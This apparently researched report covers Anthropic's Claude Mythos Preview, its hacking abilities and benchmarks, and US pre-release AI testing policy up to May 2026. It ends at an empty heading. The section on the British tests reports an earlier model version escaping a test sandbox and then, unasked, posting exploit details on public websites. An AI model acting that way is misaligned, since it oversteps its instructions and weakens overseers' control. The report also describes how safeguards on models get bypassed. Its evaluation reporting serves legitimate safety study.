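# Anthropic's Mythos model and the US government's May 2026 agreements to test AI models before release

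## US government testing of AI models before Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Four weeks later, on 5 May, the US Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let government staff test their models before release. Reuters, CNN and other news organisations connected the two events. The government was already doing a fair amount of testing before April, which is part of the answer to whether Mythos brought about the agreements.

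### What the testing involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers do not build these models specifically for hacking or chemistry, but the same model that drafts a letter may also be able to break into a company's servers. Its developer often learns how well it can do this only by testing it.

Developers train frontier models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some requests and answers. These safeguards leave the underlying ability in place, so a model that refuses to write a hacking tool may still write one for a user who gets around the refusal. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model could do therefore ask for a copy with the safeguards weakened or switched off. Developers frequently give the government such copies, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*,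 the 5 May announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the NIST unit that does the testing.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make the software do something it should not. If a back door has a worn latch that slips open when someone lifts the handle and leans on the frame, the latch is the vulnerability, and lifting and leaning is the exploit. A software flaw can go years without causing harm if no attacker works out how to use it. A person or a model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into exploits. Skill at finding vulnerabilities also helps defenders, because they need to know about the flaws as much as attackers do.

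In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. Developers also run their own tests, but they have a commercial interest in the model and lack the government's classified knowledge, such as how a nerve agent is made or which networks a foreign intelligence service has entered. Testing before release matters because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, sell only to selected customers, or delay the release. Someone has to act on the results, however, and throughout the period before Mythos it was unclear who in the United States had the power to do so.

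### The AI Safety Institute and the agreements of August 2024

The testing unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, which was created to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST after President Joe Biden signed a 2023 executive order on AI. NIST is not a regulator, and has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years.

The US AI Safety Institute reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also work together on ways to measure models' capabilities and risks and to reduce those risks. The institute planned to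 suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST called the agreements the first of their kind between the US government and the industry.

The memoranda also lacked legal force, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), so either company could have walked away. NIST presented the evaluations as building on Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration. The order was revoked within five months, but the memoranda remained in place.

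In November 2024 the institute brought together experts from other parts of the government in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST (2024) described the taskforce as a way to carry out a national security memorandum on AI that Biden had recently issued. It still existed in May 2026, when evaluators from across the government were using it to give feedback on models.

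The American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and testing continued after that. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists several kinds of work. Staff ran automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. With other agencies, they assessed whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also made quick assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, and studied how well AI agents, models that take actions on a user's behalf, withstand attacks.

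By 5 May 2026 the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but the public saw only a few. NIST expected to publish four evaluation reports on frontier models in the coming fiscal year if funding stayed level, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The total of more than 40 is good evidence that the government had a working testing programme before Mythos, but with so few results public, it is hard to judge how thorough the tests were.

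### From safety institute to standards center

Donald Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed his own three days later. The repeal did not abolish the institute (Fortune, 2025), but for some weeks its end looked likely. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that restricting AI development too tightly would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The next week Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly in their first year or two there, expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and described the institute as gutted. Fortune reported that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees might lose their jobs, and called the institute "effectively done for".

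That judgement was wrong. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he attacked the earlier approach, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security" and saying that innovators would no longer have to put up with them.

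Lutnick's instructions departed less from Biden-era policy than his rhetoric did. He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute had already been doing or preparing to do all of this under Biden. The agreements of May 2026 would go further and allow testing in classified settings. Lutnick's larger changes were to have CAISI compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden back doors in foreign models, and defend American companies against what he considered burdensome regulation abroad. He also made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

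Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the administration made testing frontier models a stated goal of the president's AI policy in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan. Most of them concern faster development, exports and competition with China. A section near the end of the plan covers national security risks in frontier models, and its first recommendation is to "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI was to lead, with help from agencies that understood cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

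The White House reasoned that the most powerful systems might pose new risks "in the near future", and it listed cyberattacks first among its examples. It added that, since American companies led the field, their models' abilities were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. The plan also called on agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep producing good evaluations.

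More than eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Trump administration had written down the policy that the May agreements put into practice, including its coverage of cyber risk. When NIST announced the agreements, it cited the plan and Lutnick's directives as the reasons for revising the earlier partnerships. This gives some reason to doubt that Mythos caused the agreements.

The plan explains why CAISI would have wanted to sign agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI at some point, but not why that happened in May. Its testing section sets no deadline and names no company. The plan is also advice that doesn't bind the agencies, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, which describes it as a "should" and not a "shall". By early April 2026, the only developers with publicly announced agreements were still the two from 2024.

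Observers at the time nevertheless saw a change of direction that spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, published on the day of the announcement, contrasts the agreements with the administration's earlier preference for speed without guardrails. According to the same article, many had expected CAISI to turn from safety to acceleration, but it had kept testing. Both observations can be true, because a small office carried on the technical work quietly while the president's senior officials talked mostly about winning a race with China.

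### What CAISI could and could not do

CAISI had no power to make a company hand over a model or to delay a release. Developers take part "on a voluntary basis", according to a NIST recruitment page. If a test had turned up something alarming, the staff could only have told the developer and other agencies. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, praises the staff's technical skill but notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

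Congress had never written CAISI's duties into law. They came from the commerce secretary and the White House, so a later secretary could have rewritten them as freely as Lutnick did. A House committee did not advance a bill to establish CAISI in law until June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI's leadership was also insecure, and in April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days.

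CAISI was also short of money. IFP puts its budget for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and puts the ratio at about eight to one. Both ratios imply British funding of between $80 million and $90 million a year. IFP estimates that CAISI would need a similar sum, $84 million, to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, or $26 million for a bare-bones version.

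CAISI's exact headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. NIST's budget submission lists 93 positions in 2026 for all its AI work, and CAISI is only one part of that, so it presumably had considerably fewer. CAISI's staff had to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and Chinese models, while the leading AI companies released new models every few months.

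In its budget submission for fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions, including two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST wanted $11 million of the increase for rapid testing of new American and foreign AI systems. According to IFP, officials prepared this request before the release of Mythos, so the administration was already planning to expand testing. The expansion would be slow, however, because the money could not arrive before October 2026, and Congress might refuse it. Mythos did little to change the sum requested. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still presented a plan for $28 million.

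CAISI had a small budget and no legal powers, so it depended on the goodwill of both the companies and the White House. Anthropic was one of its two original partners, but by the end of February 2026 the company's relations with the rest of the government had broken down.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only AI firm with clearance for confidential military use, according to the German broadcaster DW. Contract talks failed because Anthropic would not permit the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on terms that covered "all lawful uses". The Pentagon argued, in S&P Global's summary, that a private company could not be allowed to dictate how the government uses its tools in a national security emergency. That is a serious argument about who should decide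 such things in a democracy, and one can hold it without approving of what the government did next.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (PPC Land, 2026). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems. The label is usually applied to terrorists, foreign intelligence services and other hostile actors, and the government had never applied it to an American company, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also issued a directive that shut Anthropic out of the defence industry's supply base, and other defence suppliers were to cut ties with the company.

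Anthropic sued in March, saying it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. At a hearing on 24 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco doubted that the measures matched the government's stated security concern. Two days later she issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's directive while the case continued. According to a law firm's summary of her 43-page opinion, published by the legal publisher Chambers (2026), Lin found that Anthropic would probably win its case and would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

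The judge left officials free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic. In her view, however, they could not punish a company for taking a contract dispute to the press. She called such punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026). In August 2026 she ruled on the case itself and struck down the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

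During the dispute, the president ordered all agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, even though CAISI, a government body, had an agreement to test them. It is unclear whether the order interrupted the testing. By 5 May, a spokesperson had told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" in an updated form.

Lin had delayed her order by seven days to give the government time to appeal. It was due to take effect on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

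## What Mythos could do, and how well that was established

### The leak and the announcement

The public first learned of Mythos by accident, when a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos was found among close to 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files in a data store that anyone could search in late March 2026. Nolan (2026) broke the story in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the set-up of its publishing software and closed the store to searches after Fortune told it about the leak.

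In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". This seems to be the source of the phrase "far ahead", which CNN attributed to Anthropic in its 5 May article on the testing agreements, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models before launch* (2026). Anthropic's official statement in March was milder. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model brought "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and was a "step change". The boldest comparison with other companies' models therefore comes from a draft Anthropic had not published, and describes the competition as of March.

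Models had been getting better at hacking for some time. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high capability" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same week and could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in working software. Nolan also describes an earlier case in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to get into roughly 30 organisations before the company noticed.

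Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account published that day, claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. The company had not trained the model specifically to hack, and believed the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

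Carlini and colleagues also claimed thousands of further serious vulnerabilities. Professional contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. The claim of thousands depends on the unchecked reports being about as reliable as the checked ones. That may well be true, but outsiders had no way to find out, because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of the secret reports, which would let it prove later that it had held the files in April, but not that their contents were sound.

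Anthropic said it withheld the model because of the danger of misuse. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated tools for finding flaws had done. But they worried that, before then, attackers with a strong model could move faster than companies could repair their software. Giving the model only to selected organisations at first would give defenders a head start. Anthropic had no plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it wanted to sell equally strong models once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

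Anthropic may also have held the model back for a more ordinary reason. In the leaked draft, it had described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also brings a company a good deal of publicity, and critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering. None of this settles whether the claims were true, which has to be judged from the tests.

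### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that help secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

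Google and Microsoft were partners in Glasswing four weeks before they signed testing agreements with the government, so they could judge Mythos Preview from their own use of it. The third signatory, xAI, was not a launch partner.

The first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June. By then the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work, and partners and software maintainers now spent their time checking the reports, passing them on and writing repairs. The 10,000 figure is Anthropic's own and includes many flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

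### The British tests

The best early evidence from outside the company came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested Mythos Preview before its release to partners. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which a model proves it has broken into a system by retrieving hidden text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

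A capture-the-flag test covers one skill at a time, but an attack on a real company takes dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore also tests whole attacks safely on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

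Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. News coverage concentrated on the three completions, but the averages are probably the better guide to the size of the improvement. Six more steps is a clear advance, but the model's predecessor could already get halfway.

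The model failed on UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site where computers control physical equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery.

UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders and lacked much of the protective software that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also given network access and told to attack. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also have understated the model's abilities, because UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text in which developers measure how much work a model does, while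 performance was still rising.

Anthropic described similar findings from outside testers of an early version in its system card, the safety document that accompanied the model. The early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that no other frontier model had finished, but it failed on a simulated industrial system. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software.

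An earlier version of the model did escape from a different sandbox, at Anthropic. During a test, the company told it to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge, which it did after reaching the internet. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. It never reached its own underlying files or Anthropic's internal systems. The two sandbox results fit UK AISI's reading that the model could reliably beat weak defences, though nobody had yet shown that it could beat good ones.

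UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results on 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

The same publication, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, compares Mythos Preview with a longer trend. UK AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin. On the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, even under a tight token limit. The tasks were therefore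 too easy to show the limit of the model's ability, and six tasks is a small sample. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Building exploits

The evidence for Mythos Preview's abilities is much stronger for building exploits than for finding vulnerabilities. Before April, models could find flaws but could seldom exploit them. Anthropic wrote in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

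Anthropic's most widely quoted evidence of a change in capability was a test on the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in version 147 that Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed in version 148. Anthropic sorted the crashes these flaws caused into 50 categories and gave each model 250 attempts, five per category. An attempt counted as a full success if the model turned a crash into an exploit that could run any code. Opus 4.6 did this twice, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

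Anthropic disclosed in the system card that almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. When it repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an outside reading of the system card's charts. The lower rate is about 11 attempts in 250. Sceptics took the drop as a sign that Anthropic had oversold the result.

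Anthropic answered that choosing a good flaw was part of the task. Mythos Preview started from many different crashes and kept arriving at the same two flaws because they were the easiest to exploit, which is also what a skilled attacker would do. With those two flaws removed, it still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. In total, it fully exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably. The test shows that Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6 at exploiting a promising flaw once it had one, but the number 181 greatly exaggerates the range of flaws it could exploit.

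The Firefox test had two further limits. Anthropic used only the part of the browser that runs code from websites, without the sandbox and other protections that normally surround it, so a success would not have been enough to take over a user's computer. And because Opus 4.6 had found all the flaws, the test does not show how good Mythos Preview is at finding them.

The objection about two flaws applies less to a second internal test. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade three once. Mythos Preview reached grade five, complete control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets. That is a low rate, but a single success may be enough for an attacker.

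In April no public test was hard enough to measure the difference between Mythos Preview and other models properly. Within weeks, university researchers working with others released two harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 22 May. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's protections switched on. Mythos Preview built a complete exploit for 21 of the 41. No other model completed any with the standard tools, although one completed two with its own software.

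ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 repaired flaws, including some in V8 and in the core of the Linux operating system. Models had two hours per flaw, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview successfully exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. These figures are harder to dismiss than the Firefox result because they cover hundreds of flaws in many programs.

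Cheng and colleagues all work for Anthropic, and the company ran its own models on both benchmarks, so the results are only partly independent. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave every result and transcript to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, examined some of the attempts closely and found that in one, the model had carried out a plan that he and another expert had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complicated.

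Sceptics mostly did not contest the claim that Mythos Preview was ahead in building usable exploits. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers two critical studies, and the researchers behind both left open that possibility, though they expected other models to catch up as tools improved.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

OpenAI seemed to have caught up already. On 30 April UK AISI published results showing that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tests, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May, the day the government announced its new testing agreements. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with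 similar hacking ability, but on this evidence OpenAI took less than a month.

OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders. Those safeguards may explain why no wave of cyberattacks followed the release, so the lack of one is little evidence of what attackers could have done without them. This weakens the argument some sceptics made that perhaps Mythos Preview was not so dangerous either, since GPT-5.5 had been released without such a wave.

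On 11 June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published a review of the public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some early comparisons had used an internal version of Mythos Preview from before the announcement, and that version was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received on 7 April was much stronger. Several tests had also become too easy. When two models score close to the maximum, the test cannot show which is better, or by how much.

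To avoid relying on any single test, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, adapting the method of its general index of AI ability. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits. Some scores came from public leaderboards and others from the developers' own reports. Where Epoch AI believed part of a test was impossible, it lowered the maximum score. For ExploitGym, it treated 65% as full marks because the benchmark's creators had estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed the kind of attack the test asked for. It then compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

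By this measure Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If progress had continued at its earlier pace, a model this good at hacking would have appeared in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

Both estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5). Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index also comes from a few benchmarks, including one that Anthropic helped to create. Still, most of the separate results also put Mythos Preview ahead. In UK AISI's May tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, which now succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower. It is fairly safe to conclude that the April version was better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but it is hard to say how much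 better.

### Finding vulnerabilities

The case for a leap is weaker when it comes to finding vulnerabilities. The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Fort, gave small, cheap models that anyone can download the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised one of Anthropic's leading examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to an extract quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The cheapest cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the value lies much more in the system that experts build around a model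 than in the model itself. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such systems, but the conclusion could still be right.

Critics of the experiment noted that AISLE had picked out the relevant code beforehand, whereas Mythos Preview had searched entire programs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion also pointed out that the small models had raised false alarms in 12 of 18 cases. A model that reports a flaw in most of the code it sees will report the real ones too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models had received very detailed context, including hints and descriptions of the flaw to look for.

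Fort answered the haystack objection by arguing that if a model is cheap enough, a company can run it on every part of a program, and that this may find more flaws than running a far better model only on selected parts. This might work, but somebody would have to sort through all the false alarms. AISLE's experiment shows that small models can recognise some serious flaws when given the right piece of code, but not that they could have found those flaws unaided at a reasonable cost.

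Mythos Preview examined the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and reported five problems. Four were false alarms and the fifth was a low-severity vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described the results on 11 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to a higher or more advanced degree than earlier tools had.

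Curl is an unusually hard case because it is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. A meagre result there may mean that little was left to find. But it also means that the earlier tools had found most of what Mythos Preview could have found, which weakens the claim that the model was a large advance in this skill.

About two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Mozilla, by contrast, reported that the model had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. But Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that Mozilla's official security notice for that version had only 41 entries, and only three credited Anthropic's team. The trade publication SecurityWeek suggested that most of the rest were minor defects or flaws that attackers could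 not realistically reach.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* dates to 7 May, explains that the notice was short because Mozilla bundles the flaws its own staff find, putting up to 154 in a single entry. Its severity ratings contradict the suggestion that the flaws were mostly trivial. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated another 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

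An attacker could not necessarily have used all 180. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and generally does not build an exploit to see whether one would work. Because Firefox has several layers of protection, an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla's staff saw the AI models repeatedly try and fail to get past one of these layers, which Mozilla had strengthened some years before.

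It is also hard to know how much of Mozilla's sudden success was due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credited both better models and its own improved software for directing them. It had built that software before it had access to Mythos Preview, and had already found what it called an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6. Firefox's monthly count of security fixes was between 20 and 30 throughout 2025, rose to between 60 and 70 by February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April. The increase began before Mythos Preview arrived and was much larger afterwards, when over 100 people were also contributing code to the effort.

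Other companies saw a similar surge. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. The timing is equally consistent with the release of Mythos Preview and with a rise in spending. Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI had its own programme, which meant that many more people were looking for flaws with much more computing power. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Nobody has published a test comparing how many flaws old and new models find in unfamiliar code on equal budgets.

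The partners' accounts aren't conclusive either. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks, but it was describing several models, including OpenAI's. Amazon Web Services judged Mythos Preview better than earlier models. Anthropic had given both companies free access, so their praise deserves somewhat less weight.

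Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had been very good too. In its view, the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These improvements are useful in practice because false alarms take up a lot of maintainers' time. They come partly from the model's skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

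Anthropic and its critics were closer on this question than the public argument suggested. Carlini and colleagues had themselves advised companies without access to start with models already on sale. They expected those models to find many hundreds of flaws in software that nobody had yet checked with AI. The security veteran Phil Venables gave much the same advice in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). He said companies that panicked over their lack of access to Mythos could run an ordinary model on their code and worry about the results instead.

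### What people could know by 5 May

On the day the government announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the public evidence about Mythos Preview was thin. It consisted mainly of UK AISI's first round of tests, Mozilla's figure of 271 flaws with no breakdown by severity, and Anthropic's claims, most of which nobody could check. Glasswing partners and the officials Anthropic had briefed knew more.

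UK AISI's results were enough to justify concern. A government body with no stake in selling Mythos had found that the model could take over a weakly defended network without human help, and many networks are weakly defended. The evidence that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors was much weaker. When CNN repeated the words "far ahead", GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview in the most recent public tests. For a government deciding whose models to test, this was arguably more worrying than a clear lead, because it meant the danger was not confined to one company.

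The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead in building exploits came out between 13 May and 11 June, too late to have influenced the agreements through public channels. The successors that Anthropic released in June and September scored higher still. But Glasswing partners had had the stronger version of Mythos Preview since 7 April, so the whole time officials were deciding how to respond, the public was judging the model by tests of a weaker version.

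## How Washington reacted, March to 4 May 2026

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 March that the White House was preparing an executive order to remove Anthropic's products from the federal government and that the Treasury Department had already started dropping them. Five weeks later the Treasury was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. Most public information about this change comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had taken sides in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The rest comes from a few public statements and an email that Bloomberg saw.

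### Warnings before the announcement

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The report came three days after Fortune revealed that the model existed, and it named none of its sources. Officials in government and at AI companies also told Axios that OpenAI and others would soon release models that were very good at hacking.

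About a week before the announcement of 7 April, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The call included the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) attributes this account to CNBC.

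TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, which also relies on other outlets, describes what may be the same call, but dates it three weeks later and adds Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, to the participants. It reports that Vance had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos and told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." If CNBC's date is right, Vance was acting before Anthropic made its claims public.

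Anthropic said publicly that it had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before releasing it to partners. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* reports, citing an anonymous company official, that the briefings reached senior people at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Anthropic had an interest in looking open with the government, but either agency could easily have contradicted the story if it were false.

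Anthropic also told the newsletter Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, says it was unclear whether the government was taking up the offer. Two weeks later, Axios wrote that CAISI had "reportedly" been testing the model.

### The meeting with the banks

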